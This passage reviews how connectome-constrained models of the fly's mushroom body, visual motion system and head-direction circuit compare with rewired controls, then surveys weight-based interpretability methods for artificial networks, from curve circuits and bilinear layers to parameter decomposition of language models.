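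The result for the Kenyon cells' outputs reversed, even though separate tuning had supported it. It reversed because of one unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. In this model, the outputs of α′β′ cells are less useful for learning than those of the other subtypes, so the real wiring did worse when α′β′ cells made up more of the active cells. Shuffling across subtypes gave all cells similar outputs on average, so the shuffled wiring's score hardly depended on which cells were active.

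The α′β′ cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. Physiologists have reported that they are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. Liu used 17.7% as the measured lower limit. Above that limit, the model with the real wiring learned well with only 26 of 105 settings. A modeller who tuned the physiology until the model learned would usually end up with too few active α′β′ cells, and those conditions favour the real wiring.

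Liu wrote down four predictions, then repeated the analysis with new settings, random seeds and shuffled wirings. All four held. The real wiring's advantage was +0.12 with reused physiology and −0.07 within the measured limits, though the second number is based on few settings in which the model learned. A weaker reversal also appeared when rewiring could only exchange connections between neighbouring Kenyon cells. The reversal disappeared in a version of the model that ignored differences in excitability between subtypes. In that version, only 2% to 8% of the active cells were α′β′ and the real wiring easily outperformed the shuffled ones, so a modeller who left out these differences would have seen no sign of a problem.

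In recent imaging, an average odour activated about 10% of αβ cells, 30% of α′β′ cells and 7% of γ cells, the third subtype. Multiplying these percentages by the number of cells in each subtype gives about 177, 275 and 174 active cells, so α′β′ cells make up an estimated 44% of active cells (275 of 626).

With α′β′ shares around this value, the real wiring learned adequately with only one of 120 settings, and its average score was 0.51, close to guessing. The shuffled circuits learned with 34% of the settings and the rewired circuits with 28%. Since real flies learn with their own wiring, this result probably means that the model lacks something, perhaps inhibition that acts differently on each Kenyon-cell subtype, and not that scrambled connections would help flies learn. Until a model with the real wiring can learn under realistic conditions, we can infer little about the fly by comparing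 it with null wirings.

### A mirrored visual system

Liu tested flyvis with an unusual control, a mirrored connectome that should be almost as good as the real one. Every connection in it points the opposite way across the eye, so a T4 cell that receives inhibition from above in the real wiring receives it from below in the mirrored wiring. Because all columns share the same physiology, the mirrored network processes a film exactly as the real network would process the film turned upside down, except that its output is also turned upside down.

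This makes it possible to calculate an error that the mirrored network can achieve without training it. The physiology can stay the same, and the decoder only has to rotate its output by 180 degrees. The error then equals the real network's error on films rotated by 180 degrees, which was 5.36, compared with 5.25 on the original films. Liu compared this with a shuffled connectome, in which the synapse counts between each pair of cell types were moved to random positions within the filter, destroying the shapes that motion detection depends on.

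| Wiring | Reused physiology and decoder | After 2,000 steps of retraining | After 20,000 steps | Known to be achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Shuffled | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 | Unknown |

With reused parameters, the mirrored network's error was 7.01, above the 5.77 for always predicting no motion. The decoder had learned which direction each T4 and T5 subtype signals in the real network, and in the mirrored network the same subtypes signal the opposite direction. The shuffled network mostly lost its motion signals, which raises the error less than reversing them. The mirrored network scored worse than the shuffled one in all 50 flyvis models, so reusing parameters ranked a nearly perfect substitute below a damaged network.

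Retraining helped only slowly. After 20,000 steps from the real network's parameters, the mirrored wiring still performed worse than the shuffled wiring. When Liu continued training one model to 100,000 steps, the mirrored network overtook the shuffled one, but by then the real network performed worse than it had at the start. The ranking therefore depended on when training stopped.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports a similar problem with starting conditions. Dhiman trained flyvis and a randomly connected network to report the direction of a moving edge. When both started from parameters already trained on the real connectome, the loss after five training steps was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring. When both started from the same random parameters, this gap disappeared. In the first comparison, the real network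 was also less active than the random one. Most of that difference disappeared with the shared random start, and the rest disappeared when Dhiman used a degree-preserving null.

These results explain away an early advantage, but they do not show that flyvis would learn equally well with any wiring. The longest run was ten steps, compared with the 250,000 used to train the published models. If the loss is an average over the two coordinates of the direction, a decoder that always outputs zero would score 0.5, so the networks may barely have begun to learn. The degree-preserving null also kept most of the original wiring. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of about 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two connections, so at least two thirds of them remained.

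A fair test would train flyvis and its rewired controls from scratch for the full number of steps. Liu tried this with the real connectome first and reached an error of 5.59, worse than most of the published models, so there was no sound baseline for training the controls. The advantage of real over rewired wiring after full training is still unmeasured in flyvis. This gap concerns only performance on the motion task. The evidence that measured wiring improves predictions of neural activity comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' comparisons with recordings.

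### Differences between reconstructions

Researchers have several versions of the connectome, but comparisons with null wirings treat it as a fixed standard. Yad and Nabila compared nine versions of the head-direction circuit. Four came from different flies, and the other five were alternative reconstructions of three of those flies. The reconstructions differed in how researchers had filtered weak connections, proofread neurons or detected synapses.

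The distance between two versions of the wiring measures how differently the connections between cell types are distributed around the ring. The two most similar flies were 0.108 apart. Using a different synapse detector on the same images of one fly changed its measured wiring by 0.084 to 0.090, about 80% as much. A later round of proofreading changed the measured wiring by 0.104 in one fly, almost as much as the difference between the two most similar flies, and not at all in another.

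The researchers trained 40 networks on the wiring of the four flies, and 36 learned to hold a heading, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. They then moved each network's trained parameters to the wiring of another fly, matching neurons by their position on the ring. The typical error rose to between 82 and 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing. Some networks failed, with errors of 13 to 74 degrees, even on another version of the same fly's wiring that differed only by including more weak connections.

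The networks were so sensitive to connection strength that strengthening or weakening every connection by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Like a line attractor, a network needs an eigenvalue of almost exactly 1 to hold any heading indefinitely. Training had found weights that produced such a value, but small changes to them were enough to lose it. In recordings from real flies, the compass drifted gradually in darkness and was steadier when the fly could see a bright landmark, so the fly may not depend on such exact tuning.

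Adding random noise during training made the networks more tolerant but less precise. Yad and Nabila then adjusted about 30 gains, one for each cell type, to fit the new wiring. This mostly repaired the effect of different filtering, reducing the typical error from 45 to 8 degrees. It helped much less when the wiring came from a different synapse detector (83 to 61 degrees) or a different fly (88 to 57).

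Duan, Dong and Fiete describe their own head-direction model as robust, so this fragility may come partly from the training method. It still reveals a further problem with testing a rewired connectome using physiological parameters tuned for the real one, because the real wiring of another healthy fly would also fail that test.

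## Whether different trained models contain the same circuit

The 50 flyvis models have the same wiring and learned the same task, but T4c prefers upward motion in some of them and downward motion in others. All 50 could still detect motion with the same cells and connections. Researchers who study artificial networks call the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour a circuit, and have developed methods that search for circuits automatically. These methods are hard to check in large networks, where nobody knows the true circuit. Flyvis is small enough for a researcher to remove each connection in turn and measure what changes.

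Dhawan used this approach to test two circuit-finding methods on the ten models with the lowest task error, then compared circuits across all 50.

### Removing one connection at a time

Dhawan treated each of the 604 type-to-type connections as a single component, so removing the connection from Mi9 to T4d removes it in every column. The input was a film of moving stripes, and the output M was the strength of the motion that the decoder estimated in the true direction. The effect of a connection is

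effect = (M_intact − M_removed) / M_intact

If M falls from 10 to 7 without the connection, the effect is 0.3. Dhawan also measured effects for a second film, in which the stripes swapped light and dark as they moved and the decoder's estimate pointed backwards. In six of the ten models, this backward estimate was at most about 2% as strong as the estimate for the first film, so small errors could distort the effects calculated from it.

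Removing a connection leaves a gap in the receiving cell's input, and the result depends on what fills the gap. Dhawan tried four replacements:

- Zero: the cell receives nothing in place of the missing current.
- Same-stimulus mean: the cell receives the connection's average current during the same film.
- Held-out mean: the cell receives the connection's average current during six other films, which show motion in other directions.
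- Counterfactual: the cell receives the current that the connection carries, moment by moment, during the other of the two test films.

Suppose a connection delivers a steady current of 10 whatever the film shows. Replacing the current with zero could silence the receiving cell and ruin the output, but replacing it with its held-out mean would change nothing, because that mean is also 10. The connection is therefore important if we ask whether the network needs the current, but not if we ask whether the current carries information about the film.

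The choice of replacement method affected which connections ranked as most important. For the first film, an average of only 6.6 connections per model ranked in the top 20 under all three methods (zero, held-out mean and counterfactual replacement).

### Estimating the effects from a gradient

Testing 604 connections separately takes 604 simulations for each film and each kind of replacement. That is feasible in flyvis, but not in a network with billions of connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which specifies how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. If w is the weight of a connection, the estimated drop in output when that weight becomes zero is

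w × ∂M/∂w

If M rises by 0.2 for every increase of 1 in the weight, and the weight is 3, the estimate is 0.6. The method assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as the weight falls to zero, which is only approximately true in a network whose neurons have thresholds.

This formula applies to replacement with zero. If the receiving cell gets a replacement current r instead, the estimate has to subtract the effect of that current:

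w × ∂M/∂w − r × ∂M/∂x

Here ∂M/∂x is the change in output for each unit of extra input to the receiving cell, and the full calculation sums the second term over all receiving cells and time steps. In the steady-current example, suppose each unit of current adds 0.1 to the output. The first formula gives an effect of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The second gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct for replacement with the held-out mean.

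Dhawan compared the estimates with the measured effects using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the connections have the same order in both. The table averages the results over ten models and two films. Random guessing would find, on average, fewer than one of the 20 most important connections.

| Replacement in the simulation | Replacement assumed by the estimate | Rank correlation | Top 20 connections found |
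|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 10.0 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.87 | 13.1 |
| Held-out mean | Zero | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.79 | 11.4 |
| Counterfactual | Zero | 0.12 | 9.6 |

When the simulation used the held-out mean as the replacement, the correlation was 0.872 if the estimate assumed the same replacement and 0.126 if it assumed zero. The mismatched correlation was still only 0.132 when Dhawan included only the connections with the largest measured effects, so the hundreds of connections with almost no effect do not explain the low value.

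Even so, the mismatched estimate ranked a connection from the true top 20 by importance above one from outside it about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched estimate. A researcher could therefore use either estimate to make a shortlist, but the effect sizes can be trusted only if the estimate assumes the right replacement. The shortlist would also have to be longer than the list the researcher hopes to find, because even the matched estimate put only 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

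The second method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over 20 steps between the fully ablated network and the intact one. Its correlation with the held-out effects was only 0.57 for the first film and 0.39 for the second, although averaging should help when the output does not change at a constant rate. This may be because the method scales all 604 connections up together, while the simulations removed them one at a time.

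Dhawan had expected both methods to do badly on the second film and to overlook inhibitory connections in particular, but neither prediction held. When the estimates and measurements used the same replacement, inhibitory connections made up 44% to 50% of the misses, close to their share of the important connections. An early analysis had put the figure at 56% to 63%, but it compared estimates for zero replacement with effects measured using the same-stimulus mean.

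### Important connections that do not form a circuit

Important connections form a circuit only if they work without the others. To test this, Dhawan set all but the highest-ranked connections to zero and presented eight clips of stripes moving in different directions. A clip counted as reproduced if the decoder's estimate was within 45 degrees of the full model's and between half and twice as strong, and if the network's overall activity stayed within bounds. A set of connections passed if it reproduced at least six clips.

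When Dhawan ranked the connections by their true effects, a median of 320 of the 604 were needed to pass. The median was also 320 with integrated gradients, and all 604 with attribution patching. These numbers are probably coarse, since the reported medians and ranges contain only the values 80, 160, 320 and 604. Dhawan also built up sets by repeatedly adding whichever connection helped most, but none of these sets, which had up to 60 connections, passed in any of the ten models.

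Even a perfect ranking of single connections can fail in this way. Suppose ten cell types each supply a tenth of the input to another cell type, which passes the signal on through one connection. Removing that outgoing connection eliminates the output, while removing any one of the inputs reduces it by only a tenth. A short list of important connections might include the outgoing connection but none of the inputs it depends on. Setting hundreds of connections to zero can also push cells below the voltage at which they transmit anything, which no single removal would do.

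When Dhawan replaced the current through each missing connection with its average for the same stimulus, the search returned much smaller sets of connections. It succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained any route from a photoreceptor to the decoder, so most of them could not have been processing the film. The replacement currents gave the decoder the direction of motion, because a cell that prefers rightward motion sends more current on average during a rightward clip.

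A lenient test could also accept false circuits. When Dhawan required only that a set keep at least 80% of the output for one clip, sets of two to eight connections passed. Some of the most highly ranked connections produced more than three times the normal output, and a few produced more than a thousand times. The same small sets reproduced the output for at most two of the eight clips.

### Silencing T4 and T5

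Dhawan next silenced whole cell types, starting with the output of all T4 and T5 cells. If every model detects motion through these cells, as a fly does, no model should be able to reproduce the clips without them.

| Clips reproduced, out of 8 | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 or 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 |

The behaviour largely disappeared in 40 of the 50 models, but two models still passed the test. This suggests that some models signal direction partly through other cells, which could happen because the training task rewards accurate estimates whichever cells produce them.

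The test cannot show how much the rest of the network depends on T4 and T5, because silencing their eight subtypes also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs. A model could fail because its circuit no longer works or because its decoder has lost inputs it learned to use. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since the decoder relies on T4 more than on any other cell type and, according to the *Peer Review File*, typically draws some information from every type it reads.

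A referee of the flyvis paper asked for the smallest set of cells needed to detect motion. Dhawan found that when only the photoreceptors and up to 20 other cell types were kept, none of the ten models tested reproduced more than four clips. This result has the same problem, because keeping so few types also silences most of the decoder's inputs.

### Cell types needed for T4 and T5 tuning

To avoid relying on the decoder, Dhawan measured the responses of the T4 and T5 cells to stripes moving in eight directions. A subtype passed if its preferred direction stayed within 45 degrees of its preferred direction in the full model and it kept at least half of its original direction selectivity. A set of cell types met the tuning test if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes passed.

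Dhawan first kept only the 32 cell types in the motion pathways that anatomists and physiologists have described. This set met the test in only four of the 50 models. It still did far better than 1,000 sets of the same size in which randomly chosen types replaced the 11 that link the lamina to T4 and T5. None of those sets got more than one subtype right. The known pathway therefore contains cells that matter in the models, but most models also need cells outside it.

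One search started from the photoreceptors, five lamina types, T4 and T5, and added one cell type at a time. It succeeded in 25 models within 15 additions, with a median of seven. Seven additions give a circuit of 28 types, plus one lamina type that Dhawan never silenced. Mi1 was in all 25 circuits, at least one compartment of CT1 in 20, Mi4 in 17 and Mi9 in 16. The most surprising member was TmY15, which was in 23 although it is not part of the standard account of motion detection. Experimenters could test its role by silencing it in flies and recording from T4 and T5. Until they do, its importance could equally be a quirk of how the models were trained.

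The other 25 models may also contain small circuits, because a search that adds one cell type at a time can miss combinations that only work together. Dhawan found a clear case of this when repeating the search with single connections in ten models. No model met the test within 60 additions. But in the six models where the search by cell type had succeeded, Dhawan could remove connections from the successful set until only 13 to 31 of the added ones were left, along with 184 from the starting core. The search by single connections missed such sets because adding one connection often left the score unchanged, so there was no basis for choosing the next one.

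The sets that remained after this pruning are not unique. At 455 of the 615 steps, the differences between the candidates for removal were too small to measure reliably, so another run could have ended with different connections. Explanations of artificial networks can be non-unique in the same way.

The tuning test also allowed large changes in the size of responses. Dhawan's selectivity index is the difference between the responses to the preferred and opposite directions, divided by the sum of their absolute values. Responses of 3 and −1 give an index of 4/4 = 1, but so do responses of 0.03 and −0.01, where the cell hardly responds. When Dhawan also required the difference between the two responses to be between half and twice its original size, only two of the six successful sets of cell types still passed.

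### Stimuli that the models were not trained on

Models that solve a task in different ways may produce similar outputs on familiar films but different ones on unfamiliar films. Dhawan tested the models on reverse-phi, an illusion in which a pattern switches between light and dark each time it moves, and people and flies see it move the opposite way. With stripes repeating every 30 degrees, 46 of the 50 models reversed direction at 99 degrees per second, but only 25 did at 66 degrees per second. Dhawan could not explain the drop, since nearly all the models identified the direction of ordinary motion correctly at both speeds. Conventional networks trained on the same task also reversed at some speeds, so the illusion does not require the fly's wiring.

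Flies also turn when they see a stationary pattern that shades gradually from dark to light and then jumps back, and this response depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the flyvis models would signal motion in the same direction as in the fly, and that the direction would flip when the pattern was reversed. For each version, only three models signaled the correct direction, and no model did so for both.

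Another comparison used tiny changes to a film, designed to reverse the direction of motion that one flyvis model estimates. The smallest change that worked on one model worked on another only 15% of the time. Larger changes of a fixed size worked on the second model 61% of the time, so the models share some weaknesses.

### Preferred directions in all 50 models

The tuning test compares each reduced model with its own full version, so a model can pass even if its tuning differs from the fly's, for example if its T4c cells prefer downward motion. Dhawan separately checked whether the full models agree with the fly. Of the 400 preferred directions (eight subtypes in each of 50 models), only 190 were within 45 degrees of the fly's, compared with 100 expected by chance. The matches included 109 of 200 directions for T4 and 81 of 200 for T5.

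Dhawan also counted how many directions would match if the fly's layout were rotated. Besides the 190 correct directions, 92 were roughly opposite to the fly's and 118 were roughly perpendicular. About 70% of the subtypes therefore had the right axis, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and about two thirds of those also had the right direction.

These results can be compatible with the accurate preferred directions that Lappalainen and colleagues reported. They reported the median correlation across the ten models with the lowest task error, at whichever speed gave the best match. That median can be high even when a large minority of the models fail. For example, if seven models have correlations near 1 and three have correlations near −1, the median is still near 1.

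The ten best models were more realistic than the rest. Dhawan repeated the count with the moving edges from the original study and again found 190 correct preferred directions in total. In the ten best models, 51 of 80 directions were correct (64%), compared with 43% in the other 40 models. Concentrating on the best models was therefore reasonable, but a modeller who relied on one of them for preferred directions would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

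### Task error as a guide to realistic models

Choosing the ten best models helps only if lower task error indicates a more realistic model. Across all 50 models, those with lower task error tended to have more subtypes with the correct preferred direction, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.33). Dhawan found no link between task error and either whether silencing T4 and T5 abolished the behaviour or whether the search found a small circuit. With only 50 models, Dhawan could have missed a modest link.

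The ranking itself is also in some doubt. The released files contain one error score per model, but Dhawan could not establish exactly how it was calculated. Some models may rank highly partly because they were trained on the test clips.

Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested the ranking by training new ensembles under conditions as nearly identical as possible. The new models performed the task about equally well, but the cluster with the lowest task error did not reliably match the tuning physiologists have measured. Small changes in the measure of performance changed the order of the clusters.

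This weakens Lappalainen and colleagues' suggestion that a modeller could have picked out the correct T4c cluster by its low task error. The correct cluster's advantage over the downward cluster was less than 0.4%, so a change in their ranking is not surprising. Lappalainen's dissertation, *From Connectome to Computation*, claims more cautiously that predictions from the best-performing clusters "typically" matched experiments. The retraining results suggest that whether even this claim holds may depend on the training run.

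Karaneen and colleagues conclude that modellers need criteria besides task error. Recordings are the obvious choice, and the dissertation reports that a few of them were enough to identify the correct predictions in the original ensemble. But the choice of stimulus can affect which model best matches the recordings. In one of the 50 models, all eight T4 and T5 subtypes had the correct preferred direction when Dhawan used moving stripes, but only two did with a moving edge. An experimenter who compared that model only with recordings of responses to stripes would have missed the errors that appeared with the moving edge.

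## Reading function from the weights of artificial networks

Dhawan looked for circuits in flyvis by removing connections and running the model on films. Weight-based interpretability starts from the parameters instead, but a weight of 0.3 between two units means little if you don't know what either unit represents. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* divided the work into first understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights between them.

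### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

An early success came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curved edges, each at a particular orientation. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons in such networks represent anything meaningful, and *Curve Detectors* explains why these neurons made a good test. Most researchers agreed that networks detect straight edges, and curves are only slightly more complex. Artificial curves are also easy to generate.

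Cammarata, Olah and colleagues then used the weights to work out how the network detects curves. A curve can be treated as a series of short lines at gradually changing angles, so a neuron can detect one if it has positive weights from line detectors that follow the curve and negative weights from those that cross it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to implement the algorithm they had inferred. They showed synthetic curves to both networks, and the handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

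Rebuilding a mechanism is a demanding test because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably not produce working neurons. But this test covered only one family of neurons, and the researchers had first used images to work out what those neurons detect.

### Products of attention weights

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the layers update in turn. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately.

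An attention layer has several heads. Each head gives a score to every earlier token and copies most information from the tokens with the highest scores. If the current token has the vector x and an earlier one has the vector y,

score = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

where W_Q and W_K are two of the head's weight matrices. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied the product W_QᵀW_K as a single matrix. Neither matrix means much alone, because doubling every number in W_Q and halving every number in W_K leaves all the scores unchanged.

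As a small example, let the vector for "it" be (1, 0), the vector for "is" be (0, 1), and the product be [[0, 0], [3, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row. When the current token is "is", an earlier "it" gets a score of 3. When the current token is "it", an earlier "is" gets a score of 0. This head therefore attends from "is" back to "it". The product of two other matrices determines what information the head copies.

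In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the rows and columns of these products correspond to tokens. A researcher can calculate which tokens attend to which others, and which next tokens become more likely as a result, without running the model on any text. With two layers, one head can use the output of another. For example, a pair of heads can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

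These results came from very small models without MLPs. MLPs are harder to read because each unit applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sum of its inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the others.

### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoided this problem by using a different kind of layer. Each unit in a bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them together:

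output = (w · x)(v · x)

Suppose there are two inputs, and the weights are w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The output is then x₁x₂, which is the same as xᵀQx with

Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]]

Q turns (1, 1) into (½, ½) and (1, −1) into (−½, ½), so these patterns are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. Scaling both patterns to length 1 and adding up their contributions gives

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

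The unit subtracts the square of the inputs' difference from the square of their sum, then divides by 4, which gives the inputs' product. With inputs of 3 and 2, this is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6.

The same calculation works for a whole layer. The researcher chooses an output, such as the score for the digit 5, and adds up the units' matrices, weighting each by how much its unit contributes to that output. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are input patterns, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly its pattern raises or lowers the output. This rewrites the layer exactly and requires no data.

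Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Some negative patterns detect features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained separately had similar leading patterns.

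The patterns also exposed mistakes in networks trained without added noise, where some patterns relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used the weights to calculate changes that would make the network mistake an image for a chosen digit, and these changes worked much better than scrambled versions.

A stronger test came from a public challenge to find the hidden rule a network used to label images. The network labelled an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Other researchers had solved the challenge with several methods and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture. One eigenvector covers both cases because squaring gives the same result for a picture and its negative. The method can't analyze the original challenge network,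 which was not bilinear.

Language models are harder to interpret from their weights because, although their final outputs correspond to tokens, the outputs of their middle layers have no ready-made meaning. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They then used the weights to calculate how input features combine to produce output features.

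In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely after a negation. It becomes active when the input contains both a negation, such as "not", and features that would otherwise promote negative words. Neither has much effect alone. The two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, much like the ±½ of x₁x₂, because the layer roughly multiplies two quantities. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but in models of up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors were also enough to approximate most output features when those features were active, with correlations above 0.75.

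In Pearce and colleagues' comparisons, language models with bilinear layers did as well as standard ones for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers lag further behind in some settings and proposes a modified layer to close the gap. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to attention, so that a whole transformer can consist of sums and products.

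Depth is a more serious obstacle than performance. A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of inputs, and a second layer multiplies pairs of those products, so a single term in its output can contain four factors. After ten layers, a term can contain 1,024. In practice, researchers analyse one layer at a time, which requires them to know what the features between layers mean.

### Superposition and interference

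It is often hard to assign a meaning to an individual neuron, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a pattern of activity across several neurons.

Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if the features' patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

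A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A unit in the next layer can detect A with the weights (1, 0). Its input is 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is. If the unit outputs nothing for negative inputs, it responds only to A. When A and B occur together, the input falls to 0.5, so the arrangement works best if features rarely coincide.

Suppose a researcher knows the three patterns and calculates that the connection from B to this unit is −0.5. This could be inhibition that the network needs in order to function, or it could be interference, an unavoidable result of fitting three patterns into two neurons. The weights are the same in both cases. Data would help to tell them apart, because interference between features that never occur together doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

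Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe this difficulty in earlier work on large language models. The connections calculated between features were so noisy that researchers got clear circuits only by measuring the features' effects on one prompt at a time. Two newer approaches are meant to avoid the problem, one by splitting a trained network's weights into simpler parts and the other by training networks that have few weights.

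### Splitting weights into parts

Braun and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition in 2025, and later that year Bushnaq and colleagues published a version that needs less compute. Both groups worked mainly with toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a third version, VPD, to a complete language model.

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts. Every part detects one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. There are many ways to split a matrix like this. The matrix that passes two inputs through unchanged, for instance, can be split in either of these ways:

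[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[½, ½], [½, ½]] + [[½, −½], [−½, ½]]

If only one input is active at a time, the first split needs only one part in each case, while the second always needs both. The reverse is true if the inputs are always equal or opposite, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1). The weights are identical in both situations, so we need data to tell which split is simpler.

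VPD searches for a split in which the model needs as few parts as possible for each token of real text. A separate network estimates how necessary each part is for each token. The researchers then test these estimates by fully or partly removing the supposedly unnecessary parts and checking whether the output changes.

The output should stay the same whichever combination of unnecessary parts the researchers remove. Suppose that one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as necessary. This rule also prevents the method from creating a separate part for every training text, because the parts for other texts would interfere whenever they were left in. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers try random ones and also search for those that do the most damage.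 This search is the main addition to the earlier methods.

The test model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were necessary for a given token. The researchers measured accuracy with the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The loss was 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 with all the parts present, and 2.94 with only the necessary ones. The second increase is substantial, since the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

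Many parts have recognizable roles. In the second layer's attention, one part of the query matrix detects forms of "to be" and one part of the key matrix detects "it". Multiplying such parts together, as in Elhage and colleagues' product, shows how the model attends from "is" back to "it". Another pair of parts makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. This pair acts through several heads at once, and removing its contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in all of them. Researchers who study one head at a time could miss such a mechanism.

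### How small a circuit can be

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the parts of the model that produce individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for a small set of parts that would still predict "her" when they removed everything else, and then for a set that would also still predict it when they removed damaging combinations of parts.

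| Parts kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability after a search for damaging removals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts give a simple explanation. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and two recognize "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. The six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign because the explanation leaves out whatever makes the full model less certain. When other parts of the model are partly active, these six cannot stop them from producing different words.

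The 150 parts come closer to a full account, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain them all. They found the same pattern in a model's prediction of a closing bracket. Fourteen parts were enough to produce the right answer, but a more robust circuit needed 158. Many published circuits for language models have passed only the easier test, so they may be similarly incomplete.

VPD's parts are not fully robust either. After a 20-step search for damaging removals, the model's predictions differed from the original ones by 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, the difference was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because such a search can combine many tiny interference effects that would never matter in practice. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

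Their circuit diagrams also leave out the function that turns one part's output into the next part's input. The links show only a gradient-based estimate of how strongly one part influences another, so nobody could run the diagram on its own to predict the model's next word.

The researchers tested whether the parts are useful by editing one. The part they edited becomes active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output pattern so that the model would complete them with "o", making a surprised face. They chose this task because only a few parts seemed to be involved. The edit worked, with some side effects. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text elsewhere.

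### Using activations to guide the split

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) found in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD worked poorly on larger models. They gave a language model five pieces of text, four that activated the same part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model and matrix | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
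|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, middle layer | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B, middle layer | 22% | 57% |

The ASPD method learns features of the activations and parts of the weights together. Each part has one feature that switches it on, and the parts must reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. VPD instead evaluates parts mainly by their effect on the model's final output, which is a less direct signal when many layers lie between a part and that output.

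The comparison may not show VPD at its best, because Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix at a time, while Bushnaq and colleagues split all of their model's matrices together. ASPD also has an easier task, because it does not require unnecessary parts to be removable in any combination. The researchers left this requirement out because adding it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without it, ASPD's parts may be easier to name but give a less complete account of what the weights do.

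Other results suggest that the parts do affect the model as expected. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts most closely linked to a feature changed that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts did. For VPD the factor was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

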